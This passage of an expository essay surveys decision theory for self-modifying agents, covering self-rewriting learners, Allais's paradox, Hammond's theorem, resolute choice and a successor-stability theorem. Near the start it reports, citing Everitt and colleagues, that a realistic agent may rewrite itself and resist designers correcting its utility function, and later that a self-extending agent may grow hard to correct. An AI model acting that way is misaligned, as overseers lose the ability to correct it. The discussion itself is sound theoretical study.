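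Such built-in features don't always last. Designers often make learning agents try random actions to keep them from settling on a mistaken view of their environment. According to Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. They expect the same of some agents built to learn their values. A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

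### Agents that choose imperfectly

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always takes an action with the highest expected value. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that either choose slightly suboptimal actions or choose optimally but with a slightly wrong utility function, inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Only suboptimal choice can lead to losses that grow over time.

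Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 accepts any plan whose value is within 0.1 of the best. It could install a series of successors that act perfectly for 44 steps and earn nothing from the 45th step on. Seen from the first step, everything after step 44 is worth at most 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, so the plan is acceptable. But at the 45th step, the agent's remaining future is worth 0 instead of 10.

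The general bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t − 1) × δ at the first step. If the agent accepts a loss of at most ε as seen from the first step, it can lose at most ε/γ^(t − 1) at step t, or the largest possible loss, 1/(1 − γ), if that is smaller. In the example, the limit is 0.11 at step 2, 0.26 at step 10 and 0.74 at step 20. The limit rises faster with heavier discounting. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the same tolerance, the agent could lose the maximum by the sixth step.

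An agent that can't rewrite itself and applies the tolerance of 0.1 afresh at every step would reject the plan at step 45, because it no longer discounts the loss that begins there and the plan is then worth 10 less than the best. An agent that can modify itself can replace this later self with one that carries out the plan. This difference depends on the fixed agent reconsidering at every step. A fixed policy that only had to look good enough from the first step could also take 44 good steps and no good ones after that.

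The bound limits the average loss over possible histories, so the agent can lose much more in an unlikely one. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the agent installs a successor that will earn nothing forever if the first percept is a certain one with a 1% probability. At the first step, the expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, but if that percept comes, the agent loses everything from the second step on.

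When the tolerance is zero, the bound is zero at every step, which gives a shorter proof of Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues note that their version holds with probability one rather than for every sequence of percepts. This distinction makes no difference at any given step if there are finitely many percepts and each always has a positive probability, as in the original model.

The other imperfections persist, but rewriting doesn't make them grow, because an agent that maximises perfectly judges each successor by the same slightly mistaken standard that it applies to everything else. By Theorem 16, its successors will also act optimally by that standard.

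That doesn't make the mistake small. With a discount factor of 0.9:

- *Wrong utilities*: if the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, its estimate of any policy is off by at most 0.1. It may overrate the policy it chooses by that much and underrate the best one by as much, so it can lose up to 0.2.
- *Wrong beliefs*: if its probabilities for the next percept are off by at most one percentage point, it can lose up to about 1.65. Errors build up as it looks further ahead, but the limit is the same whichever step it starts from.
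- *Wrong discounting*: the agent prefers seven steps of full utility followed by nothing, which it values at 5.2, to seven steps of nothing followed by full utility for ever, which it values at 4.8. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, these are really worth 6.8 and 93.2.

An impatient agent can therefore do very badly from the start, even though its values never drift. If it also chooses suboptimally, it can lose even more.

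Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases and don't claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. They also point out that the growing losses don't matter to someone who cares only about discounted utility, since by that measure the 44-step plan loses only 0.097. The losses matter if people care about the 45th step as much as the first and the discount factor is only a convenience, for instance because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Telling the agent about its imperfection wouldn't necessarily help, because it could make the same errors when reasoning about the imperfection.

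### Rewriting the way one learns

The agents discussed so far know what each rewrite would make them do. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) drops this assumption and considers agents that approve a rewrite only if they can prove that it meets a safety criterion. The criterion is hard to choose because one that is too lenient lets the agent approve obviously bad changes, and one that is too strict prevents it from making even obviously good ones.

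*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as computer programs, which may run for ever without producing an answer. It proves that no computable procedure that takes in a program and always returns one can improve the behaviour of every program. By Kleene's recursion theorem, each such procedure leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. This limits any general recipe for self-improvement, but it doesn't conflict with Theorem 16, which shows only that a realistic agent won't get worse by its own standard.

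*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models a more practical design, in which an agent built around an unchanging language model rewrites its own prompts, tools and code using material from its past failures. The theory assumes that the mix of tasks users bring doesn't depend on which version of the agent they are using. This assumption plays much the same role as modification-independence and could fail in a similar way, for example if users gave harder tasks to an agent that had visibly improved.

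Other changes affect how well an agent can learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that makes a change if and only if it can prove that the change will immediately increase its utility. Such a change can undermine the conditions for learning. Suppose an agent that classifies images widens the range of rules it considers until one of them fits all 1,000 of its examples. Its score on those examples goes up, but so many rules may now fit them that the agent can infer little from them about the next image. Requiring a proof doesn't prevent this, because the agent has to prove only an immediate gain. A realistic agent that understood the effect would also count the later losses.

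*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human oversight. An agent that keeps extending what it can represent may eventually stop generalising from a finite number of corrections. People could then find it increasingly hard to correct, even while it performs well in the short term and keeps its utility function.

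## An agent that prizes certainty, followed through a decision tree

The realistic agent in the previous section hands its future only to policies that act as well as its own, and the proof depends on its maximising expected utility. An agent with another rule can disagree with its later self even if the rule never changes. The best-known example, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, involves two choices:

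- *Choice 1*: $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- *Choice 2*: a 10% chance of $5 million, or an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reports that the most common pattern in experiments is to take the certain million in Choice 1 and the chance of $5 million in Choice 2. No expected utility maximiser can do both. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1 and $1 million utility v. Taking the certain million requires v > 0.10 + 0.89v, or 0.11v > 0.10, but taking the chance of $5 million in Choice 2 requires 0.10 > 0.11v.

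A simple rule does produce the pattern. Suppose an agent gives each lottery this score and takes the option with the higher one:

```
(1.2 + chance of $5 million) / (0.1 + chance of nothing)
```

The agent prizes certainty because an option's score falls as the chance of getting nothing rises, and falls most steeply when that chance is close to zero. In Choice 1, the certain $1 million scores 12 and the lottery scores 11.8. In Choice 2, the chance of $5 million scores 1.30 and the chance of $1 million scores 1.21.

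### The same white ball from two urns

Lotito retells Howard Raiffa's version of the problem, in which an agent draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize. If it is white, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent announces at 8:55 what it will do if the ball is white, draws at 9:00, and chooses at 9:05.

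The urn is rich if an orange ball pays $1 million, and poor if it pays nothing. With the rich urn, planning to take the million guarantees $1 million. Planning to gamble gives a 10% chance (0.11 × 10/11) of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. These are the options in Choice 1. With the poor urn, the same two plans give the options in Choice 2. The agent therefore plans to take the million if the urn is rich and to gamble if it is poor.

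At 9:05, with a white ball in its hand, the agent faces the same two options whichever urn it drew from. It had planned to gamble if the urn was the poor one and take the million if it was the rich one. By the scoring rule, the million is worth 12 and the gamble 11.05, so the agent takes the million even if it drew from the poor urn, which breaks its plan. Its tastes haven't changed since 8:55, and it has learned nothing that its plan didn't allow for.

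This can cost the agent money. If it cares little about $100, it will pay that much at 8:55 to make the gamble binding, and another $100 at 9:05 to be released from it. It could have had the million without paying either fee. If a deputy were to choose at 9:05 instead, the agent would prefer a reckless deputy, who would gamble, to one that shares the agent's scoring rule.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to Allais's numbers. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out the argument using finite decision trees. A tree has decision nodes, where the agent moves, chance nodes with known probabilities, and end points, each with an outcome. A behaviour norm names at least one acceptable move at every decision node. Hammond imposes three conditions on it:

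- *Unrestricted domain*: the norm covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the given outcomes.
- *Consistency in subtrees*: the norm accepts the same moves at a node whether the node sits inside a larger tree or the tree begins there.
- *Consequentialism*: if the same lotteries are achievable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever shape the trees have.

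A norm meets these conditions if and only if it always maximises a complete and transitive ordering of lotteries that satisfies independence. Trees without chance nodes are enough to prove the ordering, as Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, points out. Say that L is at least as good as M if the norm accepts L when only L and M are on offer. Completeness follows because the norm has to accept something, a feature that a later section examines. For transitivity, suppose that L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N:

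1. Some lottery must be acceptable when all three are on offer. Suppose it is N.
2. Build a tree in which the agent either takes L at once or moves on to a choice between M and N. The same three lotteries are achievable, so N must still be acceptable, and so must moving on.
3. M is at least as good as N, so M is acceptable at the later choice too. M is therefore acceptable from all three.
4. The same reasoning, with a later choice between L and M, makes L acceptable from all three.
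5. Now let the later choice be between L and N. L is acceptable in the whole tree, so it is acceptable there, which means that L is at least as good as N.

If M or L was acceptable to begin with, the proof starts at a later step. Unlike the money pump, it doesn't require the agent to care about money.

Independence needs a chance node. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, derive it from a pair of trees, in which square brackets mark a decision and round ones a chance event:

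```
Tree 1              Tree 2

[ ]--- L            ( )--- α ---[ ]--- L
 |                   |           |
 +---- M             |           +---- M
                     |
                     +-- 1 - α ------- N
```

1. Suppose the agent finds L at least as good as M, so that L is acceptable in Tree 1.
2. The decision in Tree 2 offers the same two lotteries. If the agent decides there as it would in Tree 1, L is acceptable there as well.
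3. In Tree 2, choosing L gives the mixture αL + (1 − α)N, and choosing M gives αM + (1 − α)N. Since the agent's behaviour in the tree maximises its ranking of lotteries, the mixture with L is at least as good as the mixture with M.
4. The steps also work in reverse, so the agent ranks the two mixtures exactly as it ranks L and M.

The poor urn is Tree 2 with the certain million as L, the gamble as M, nothing as N and α equal to 0.11. The agent prefers L to M but prefers the mixture of M and N to the mixture of L and N, so it can't satisfy every step.

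The proof requires α to be positive. If α were zero, both plans in Tree 2 would lead to N for certain, so both would be acceptable, and the agent would have to find any L and M equally good. Hammond therefore leaves out branches with zero probability.

These three conditions don't force an agent to maximise expected utility. A lexicographic agent that puts survival before money satisfies independence, so it meets all three and never breaks a plan. To exclude it, Hammond adds a continuity condition on behaviour: if a move remains acceptable while the probabilities in a tree approach some positive limits, it must also be acceptable at the limits. Suppose this agent is choosing between a 10% risk of death with no reward and a slightly higher risk with £10 if it survives. It refuses the money however small the extra risk is, but takes it once the extra risk is exactly zero, which violates the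 condition. With continuity added, behaviour must maximise expected utility, which Gul and Lantto state for monetary prizes as their Theorem 1.

Hammond regards consistency in subtrees as almost tautological. Once the agent reaches a node, it can choose only among the options in the rest of the tree, and an earlier recommendation does not bind it. If the agent cares about keeping a resolution, the description of the outcomes should include whether it did.

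The same move can make Allais's pattern consistent with maximising expected utility. Suppose the agent assigns utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and −0.5 to a fourth outcome, ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. In Choice 1, the certain million has an expected utility of 0.9 and the lottery 0.896. In Choice 2, the chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.1 and the chance of $1 million 0.099. The agent therefore makes both of Allais's choices. It also keeps its plans. With the poor urn, it foresees that gambling after drawing a white ball would mean turning down a certain million, so it plans at 8:55 to take the million, and does. The poor urn no longer offers the same lotteries as Choice 2, because only the urn can lead to the fourth outcome.

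Hammond accepts that consequentialism has meaning only for a specific set of outcomes, and he doesn't treat the theorem as a full justification of expected utility. He thinks the theorem means that anyone who proposes another theory must explain how an agent should make decisions in sequence.

### Living with a later self that disagrees

Mark Machina replies that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility has no reason to treat a subtree as a fresh problem. He accepts dynamic consistency as a reasonable demand, but not the further assumption of *separability*, which requires the agent to decide at each node as if the tree began there. (Machina calls it "consequentialism", in a narrower sense than Hammond's.) A risk that the agent ran at 9:00 is over by 9:05, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", as Machina puts it, but it can still be relevant to the agent's later choices.

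Lotito explains that at 9:05 such an agent evaluates the whole lottery it faced at 8:55, including the 89% chance that the ball would be orange. With the poor urn, it still compares a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, so it gambles as planned. With the rich urn, it takes the million. It keeps both plans, but it chooses differently from identical options because of a prize it can no longer win. It isn't a consequentialist agent in the thin sense, since the available lotteries don't determine its choice, and a deputy that took over at 9:05 would need to know which urn the ball came from.

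The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) by comparing three ways of dealing with a later self. The differences are clearest when tastes actually change, as in Hammond's example of a potential drug addict. His first choice is to try the drug and then stop, his second is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

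- A *naive* chooser follows whatever plan looks best at the time. He starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will later want and rules out plans he won't carry out. He never starts.
- A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it. He tries the drug and stops.

The agent with the scoring rule can face the poor urn in the same three ways.

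| Way of choosing | Plan at 8:55 | Choice at 9:05 | Lottery, seen from 8:55 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | gamble | million | 11% chance of $1 million | 1.21 |
| Sophisticated | million | million | 11% chance of $1 million | 1.21 |
| Resolute | gamble | gamble | 10% chance of $5 million | 1.30 |

Sophistication keeps the agent from breaking its plan, but doesn't get it a better lottery, and can even lead it to turn down the urn. Suppose that at 8:55 someone offers the agent a ticket with a 9% chance of $5 million in place of the urn. The sophisticated agent takes the ticket, because the ticket scores 1.28 and it expects to get only 1.21 from the urn. The resolute agent keeps the urn and gets a 10% chance of the same prize. McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds of this kind.

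An agent may still be unable to be resolute, since nothing stops it from taking the million at 9:05. In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito reports McClennen's answer, which treats the agent as a series of selves that can bargain with each other. An agent can be expected to carry out a resolute plan if both its earlier and later selves do better with the plan than without it. The ticket case meets this condition, because the earlier self prefers a 10% chance to a 9% chance, and a later self with a white ball is far better off with the gamble than it would have been with the ticket. Without the ticket, the condition fails, because the later self prefers the million and gains by breaking the plan.

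### Which demand supports which condition

Hammond's conditions combine demands that an agent could accept separately. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* divides them into dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of sequential choice, and traces all three to a single consequentialist hypothesis about whole trees and their subtrees. Reduction requires a tree to lead to the same result as a single choice among the lotteries achievable in it.

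With the poor urn, the naive agent gives up dynamic consistency, the resolute agent gives up separability, and the sophisticated agent gives up reduction. The sophisticated agent gives up reduction because it takes the 10% chance of $5 million in Choice 2 but ends up with the 11% chance of $1 million when it faces the same two lotteries in stages.

Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, shows that different requirements on dynamic choice support ordering and independence. The proof of transitivity above assumes that an agent ignores options it has passed over by its own choice, while the proof of independence assumes that it ignores prizes it has missed by chance. Someone who thinks missed prizes are relevant, as Machina does, can reject independence and still rank all lotteries in a complete and transitive order, as the scoring rule does.

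*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* discusses cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes independence, and a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which relaxes ordering. The paper criticises Hammond's argument but constructs a related one in which agents that violate the standard conditions expose themselves to a series of losing bets.

### Straight indifference lines that aren't parallel

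Gul and Lantto ask what remains of independence if one takes Machina's objection seriously. They keep dynamic consistency by assuming that the agent's behaviour in every tree maximises a fixed ranking of lotteries, which is continuous and favours higher chances of larger prizes. They replace full separability with a weaker condition. If the best lottery achievable at the start is still available at a later node, and every other option there was also achievable at the start, then choosing that lottery must be acceptable. The agent can't be disappointed at such a node, because the best lottery is still available, or elated, because nothing better has been added.

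According to their Theorem 2, this demand is equivalent to *betweenness*: if an agent finds L and M equally good, it finds every mixture of them just as good. To see why, suppose first that some mixture αL + (1 − α)M were worse than L and M. Let the agent either take L at once or enter a branch that gives it a choice between L and M with probability α, and M otherwise. The best lotteries it can achieve are L and M, so it may enter the branch intending to choose M. But L is also available at the later choice, so taking L there must be acceptable. Doing so produces the mixture, which therefore can't be worse than L.

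Now suppose some mixtures were better than both L and M. Let s be the smallest share of L among the best mixtures.

1. Let the agent either take L at once or enter a new branch. With probability s, the branch leads to a choice between L and the best mixture, and otherwise it gives M.
2. Entering the branch and choosing L produces the best mixture, so this plan is optimal.
3. The best mixture is itself on offer at the later choice, so taking it there must also be acceptable.
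4. Doing so reduces the overall share of L to s × s. If s were 0.5, for example, a mixture with a share of 0.25 would be just as good.
5. That contradicts the assumption that s was the smallest share.

A strict preference for mixtures isn't always foolish. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Gul and Lantto reply that such cases depend on fairness in handing out something indivisible, and may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

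Betweenness makes indifference lines in the triangle of lotteries straight, but not necessarily parallel. Under the scoring rule, for example, they all fan out from a single point outside the triangle. With the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of $5 million on the vertical one, that point is (−0.1, −1.2). The line through the certain million has a slope of 12, and the line through the 10% chance of $5 million has a slope of 1.3. In each of Allais's choices, the segment that joins the two options has a slope of 10. The indifference line is therefore steeper than the segment at the certain million and flatter at the 10% chance of $5 million, which would be impossible if the indifference lines were parallel.

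Theorem 2 gives two further demands that are equivalent to betweenness. One is that the agent can plan for different contingencies separately. If "drive if it rains, cycle if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny" are both optimal, then "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny" must be optimal too. The other is that the agent acts in each tree as if it maximised expected utility, though the utility function may differ between trees. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $5 million, the agent with the scoring rule treats $1 million as worth about 0.92 with the rich urn and 0.57 with the poor one. An observer who saw only these numbers might think the agent's values had changed, although it has used the same rule throughout.

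Under the weaker demand, the agent may still consider the colour it didn't draw. A certain million wasn't achievable with the poor urn at 8:55, so the demand doesn't apply to the choice at 9:05, and Gul and Lantto's agent carries out its plan to gamble. Requiring separability as well would leave the agent much less freedom. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, require an agent to keep its plans, to ignore risks it has already escaped, and to use rules from the same family at every stage and for the plan as a whole. Under these requirements, an agent whose rules satisfy betweenness can depart from expected utility in at most one stage of a tree.

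Sarin and Wakker find that these requirements are less restrictive when probabilities are unknown. An agent that considers a set of probability estimates, and judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives, can meet all the requirements at every stage. This is consistent with Hammond's result, because Sarin and Wakker impose their requirements only on the tree at hand, while Hammond imposes his on every finite tree.

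### Regret that the agent could have predicted

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) now starts the argument from judgements about regret instead of plans. Hammond writes that plans are often inconsistent, but that this doesn't matter in itself, because only the move the agent actually makes at each node has consequences. For every pair of lotteries, there is a judgement about which of them would be regrettable if the other were available. These judgements are *prerational* if some rule of behaviour could avoid regrettable lotteries at every node of every finite tree, and could reach all the lotteries that aren't regrettable.

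Regrettable here means mistaken. Someone who takes a good gamble and loses has been unlucky, and has nothing to regret in this sense.

By Hammond's Theorem 6.3, judgements are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and the sure-thing principle, a version of independence for events without known probabilities. The agent with the scoring rule fails the test with the poor urn. At 8:55, an 11% chance of $1 million is regrettable because the agent could have a 10% chance of $5 million. At 9:05, the gamble is regrettable because the agent could have a certain million. Whatever the agent does if the ball is white, its choice is regrettable by one of its own judgements. The agent that puts survival before money passes the test, and Hammond again needs continuity to exclude it.

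The theorem covers only regret the agent could have foreseen. Real agents plan with simplified trees and run into possibilities they left out, a problem Hammond defers to later work.

The statistician Leonard Savage was in the same position as the agent with the urn. He had made both of Allais's choices, and when he saw that they violated independence, he decided that one of them was an error. He compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly higher. The man then reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage changed his preferences to remove the conflict, which Hammond thinks rationality requires.

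The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Hammond quotes, considers behaviour irrational if the person would want to change it after seeing it analysed, and he accepts that people can differ in how much they care about an axiom. By that standard, Savage's original choices were irrational for Savage, but someone who understands the urn and still wants to make both of Allais's choices isn't making a mistake.

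## A leader who must choose a successor

Someone who sticks to Allais's choices after careful thought may not be making a mistake, but will still have trouble delegating. With the poor urn, for example, the agent that prizes certainty prefers a deputy unlike itself. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* builds a theorem on such mismatches. The theorem assumes only that the agent is consequentialist in the thin sense and that, roughly, it would choose to behave as it already does.

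### The succession setup

The essay introduces its model with the example of an organisation's retiring head, who must name a successor. Nobody knows yet what decision the successor will face.

Each possible decision is a *scenario*, an ordered list of lotteries with one lottery for each action. All scenarios share the same finite set of outcomes and have the same number of actions, at least two. An action is only a position on the list, so "action 1" may mean signing a contract in one scenario and closing a factory in another. The agent can take a single action or randomise. The lottery it *reaches* is the average of the listed lotteries, weighted by its probability of taking each action. A consequentialist agent must respond to the same list with the same probabilities every time.

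A *succession setup* consists of a leader, a list of candidates, and at least two scenarios with fixed probabilities. Events unfold in this order:

1. The leader appoints one of the candidates, possibly at random.
2. Chance selects a scenario, with probabilities that don't depend on whom the leader appointed.
3. The successor takes an action in that scenario, again possibly at random.
4. The lottery attached to that action produces an outcome.

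Each candidate therefore offers the leader a single lottery. If a candidate would get an apple in one scenario and a banana in another, and the two scenarios are equally likely, appointing it gives an even chance of either fruit. The leader, too, chooses from a list of lotteries, and the model has as many candidates as actions so that this list counts as a scenario. A consequentialist leader can respond only to the list, not to how a candidate would bring its lottery about. The candidates don't have to be consequentialist.

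### What a stable leader has to do

The obvious definition of a stable leader is one that always appoints a candidate who would take each action with the same probability as the leader would, in every scenario. This asks too much, and the essay relaxes it in three steps:

- *There may be no such candidate.* The leader therefore has to appoint one only if the list contains one.
- *Different actions can have the same consequences.* If two buttons ring the same bell, a leader who would press the left one has no reason to reject a candidate who would press the right one. It is enough for the candidate to reach the same lottery as the leader would in every scenario. Such a candidate is a *valid successor*.
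- *Several appointments can have the same overall result.* If the list contains a valid successor, the leader only has to end up with the overall lottery that a valid successor would produce.

The final version is lenient. Suppose that in each of two equally likely scenarios the leader would toss a coin to choose between an apple and a banana. A candidate who would take the apple in one scenario and the banana in the other behaves differently from the leader in both, but still has an even chance of taking each fruit overall. The leader may appoint this candidate and still count as stable.

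This leniency makes the theorem stronger, because the same conclusion follows from a weaker assumption. The essay mentions a neater definition, which requires the leader to match, whenever it can, the lottery it would get by appointing itself. That definition would assume more, because it would also cover lists with no valid successor.

Arbital calls an agent stable in some respect if its successor thinks as it does in that respect. The essay's definition depends only on which lotteries the successor reaches. A machine could therefore meet it by handing over to a printed table of instructions, as long as following the table led to the same results.

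### One list that demands two different choices

Since an agent can randomise, it can reach any mixture of the lotteries on its list, and these mixtures form a convex set. A direction is *free* if the lottery that the agent actually reaches could move some distance that way and stay inside this set. According to Lemma 1, the first step in the theorem's proof, if a direction is free for a reflectively stable consequentialist in one scenario, the opposite direction is not free for it in any scenario.

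To prove this, we assume the contrary. Suppose the leader reaches lottery L1 in scenario 1 and L2 in scenario 2, but could also have reached L1 + d and L2 − d, respectively. Here d is a nonzero vector whose entries sum to zero, so adding it shifts probability between outcomes. If the possible shift is larger in one scenario than in the other, convexity lets us shrink the larger shift to match. We can then build two succession setups, each with two equally likely scenarios. Scenario 3, which appears only in the second setup, leads to L2 − d whatever the successor does.

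```
Setup 1             scenario 1   scenario 2   overall
valid successor     L1           L2           ½(L1 + L2)
rival               L1           L2 − d       ½(L1 + L2 − d)

Setup 2             scenario 1   scenario 3   overall
rival               L1 + d       L2 − d       ½(L1 + L2)
valid successor     L1           L2 − d       ½(L1 + L2 − d)
```

The leader sees the same two lotteries in the same order in both setups. To be stable, it must end up with the first lottery in setup 1 and the second in setup 2, and these lotteries differ by ½d. But a consequentialist leader responds the same way to the same list, so it is unstable in at least one setup.

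The argument also works with more candidates or scenarios. Each extra candidate reaches a lottery in scenario 1 that is the same in both setups, and reaches L2 − d in scenario 2 of both, so the two lists still match. Any extra scenarios have probability zero.

Allais's two choices fit this pattern exactly. The agent that prizes certainty takes the certain million in Choice 1. Moving to the other option would take 11 percentage points from $1 million, and add 10 to $5 million and 1 to nothing. In Choice 2 it takes the 10% chance of $5 million, and moving to the other option would reverse each of those changes. Let d be the change in Choice 1. The two setups then look like this:

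| Setup | Candidate | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid successor | 5% | 50% | 45% | 2.27 |
| 1 | rival | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 2.20 |
| 2 | rival | 5% | 50% | 45% | 2.27 |
| 2 | valid successor | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 2.20 |

In setup 1, the successor will face one of Allais's choices, and the agent appoints a candidate like itself. In setup 2, the successor will either face Choice 1 or get an 11% chance of $1 million whatever it does. Here the agent appoints the rival, who would turn down the certain $1 million in Choice 1.

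### Only corners

The proof also holds when scenarios 1 and 2 are the same. Suppose an agent reaches a lottery strictly between two others it could have reached. It could then move in either of two opposite directions within a single scenario, which contradicts Lemma 1. A reflectively stable consequentialist can therefore reach only corner points of the set of available lotteries.

If the lotteries of three actions form a triangle, only the three corners remain, and each corner is the lottery of one action. The agent never randomises between actions that lead to different lotteries. If the three lotteries lie on a line instead, the agent never ends up with the middle one.

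When there are only two possible outcomes, say an apple and a banana, Lemma 1 is enough to characterise the agent's behaviour. Every lottery over the two lies on one segment, which has two directions, so the agent must either always get the highest available chance of the apple or always get the lowest. With three or more outcomes there are infinitely many directions, and the rest of the theorem shows how the agent's choices in different scenarios are related.

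The thin notion of consequentialism admits some strange agents, but requiring stability rules them out. One example is the agent that always chooses action 1. If both scenarios list an apple first and a banana second, this agent would take the apple in either. But it would appoint a successor who always takes the banana if that candidate were listed first, even if the next candidate were an exact copy of itself.

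An agent that picks evenly at random fails for a different reason. Suppose both scenarios offer the lotteries (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so the agent reaches (0.5, 0.5) in each. A valid successor also gives (0.5, 0.5) overall. A rival that randomises in scenario 1 but takes the second action in scenario 2 gives (0.375, 0.625). The agent chooses between these two candidates by tossing a coin, so it reaches (0.4375, 0.5625) instead of the required (0.5, 0.5).

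The agent that assigns numbers to outcomes and picks the expected value closest to 12 does no better, though it seems more purposeful. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, the first offering outcomes worth 13 and 20, and the second outcomes worth 13 and 10. The agent would take 13 in both, so a valid successor has an expected value of 13. A rival who would take 13 in the first and 10 in the second has an expected value of 11.5, which is closer to 12, so the agent appoints the rival.

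### The mother and the coin

A mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets a treat is harder to dismiss than these three agents. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) uses her to defend preferences that violate independence. If the outcomes are "daughter gets it" and "son gets it", she reaches (0.5, 0.5) when she could have reached (1, 0) or (0, 1). She can't be a reflectively stable consequentialist, because (0.5, 0.5) isn't a corner.

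Suppose a mother who would toss a coin to decide whether her son or daughter gets a treat has to go out and leave it with a babysitter. There is a 50% chance that the treat contains nuts, which her daughter can't eat, in which case her son will get it. Otherwise the babysitter decides. A babysitter who would toss a coin gives the daughter a 25% chance overall, while one who would choose the daughter gives her a 50% chance. The mother cares about equal chances, so she hires the second babysitter, which makes her unstable by the essay's definition.

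Her choice doesn't seem like a defect, because it gives the children equal chances, while hiring someone who would behave as she does would favour her son. The problem is the assumption that she would still toss a coin if she were at home with a nut-free treat. A mother who remembered that her daughter had risked missing out would give her the treat without tossing a coin. This mother's choice would depend on more than the available lotteries, so she wouldn't be a consequentialist in the thin sense. But she could be stable in the everyday sense, since she would want a babysitter to follow the same plan.

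Even without a babysitter, consequentialism has the odd implication that the mother will never hand over the treat. Once the coin has landed in her son's favour, she can give him the treat, give it to her daughter or toss again. She had the same lotteries before the toss and chose to toss, so if only the available lotteries can influence her choice, she will toss again every time.

Gul and Lantto quote Machina's objection that such arguments presuppose separability, and it applies here too. Consequentialism requires the successor to ignore the scenarios that didn't arise, which is separability. Stability requires the leader to approve of what the successor will do, which is close to dynamic consistency, and treating each candidate as a single lottery is reduction. The theorem relies on much the same assumptions as Hammond's. It has the advantage of stating them without mentioning preferences,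 but it gives someone who prefers the coin no new reason to accept them.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent cares about a gamble in its own right, and not only for the outcomes it can lead to, we can't show that her behaviour over time is irrational. The mother seems to be such an agent, because a fair chance for both children is part of what she wants.

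### How much can an outcome contain?

Perhaps we have described the mother's outcomes in too little detail. If "daughter gets it after a fair toss" and "daughter gets it as a favourite" are different outcomes, the mother can give the first a higher utility. She then tosses the coin because doing so leads to better outcomes, and her preference no longer conflicts with expected utility.

Verbeek discusses the worry that this defence would empty the theory of content, since a suitable description could excuse any choice. To limit the defence, the philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Verbeek still thinks the defence fails for consequentialists, because they consider only the future, and the fairness of a toss is in the past once the coin has landed. Considering only the future would also exclude guilt, disappointment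 and regret from deliberation. Verbeek therefore concludes that rationality can't require people to be consequentialists in this sense.

A similar dispute concerns things that people do for their own sake. *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* gives the example of someone who wants to climb a mountain. She doesn't want someone to set her down on the summit or give her the feeling of having climbed it. One response is that any proposition can describe an outcome, including "I climb the mountain". But on that view, a person who obeys a moral rule regardless of the results is also pursuing an outcome, that of obeying the rule, so we learn nothing about her by calling her a consequentialist.

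Game theorists broaden what counts as an outcome in the same way. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) gives an example in which you are about to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara. You would slam the door if you thought she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and otherwise leave quietly. Your choice depends on something that never happens, but it counts as consequentialist if an outcome includes what Barbara would have done. Perea therefore defines consequentialism relative to a list of the consequences that matter to a given player, and follows Hammond in including everything the player cares about.

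The essay's theorem can't allow this much freedom, because stability has to hold in every succession setup. Every scenario must be possible in principle, so each action must be able to lead to each outcome. Suppose climbing is one of the actions and "I stay at the foot of the mountain in the sunshine" is one of the outcomes. Then, in some scenario, climbing the mountain would have to lead with certainty to not climbing it. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an outcome always includes the act that produces it, so this contradiction is unavoidable.

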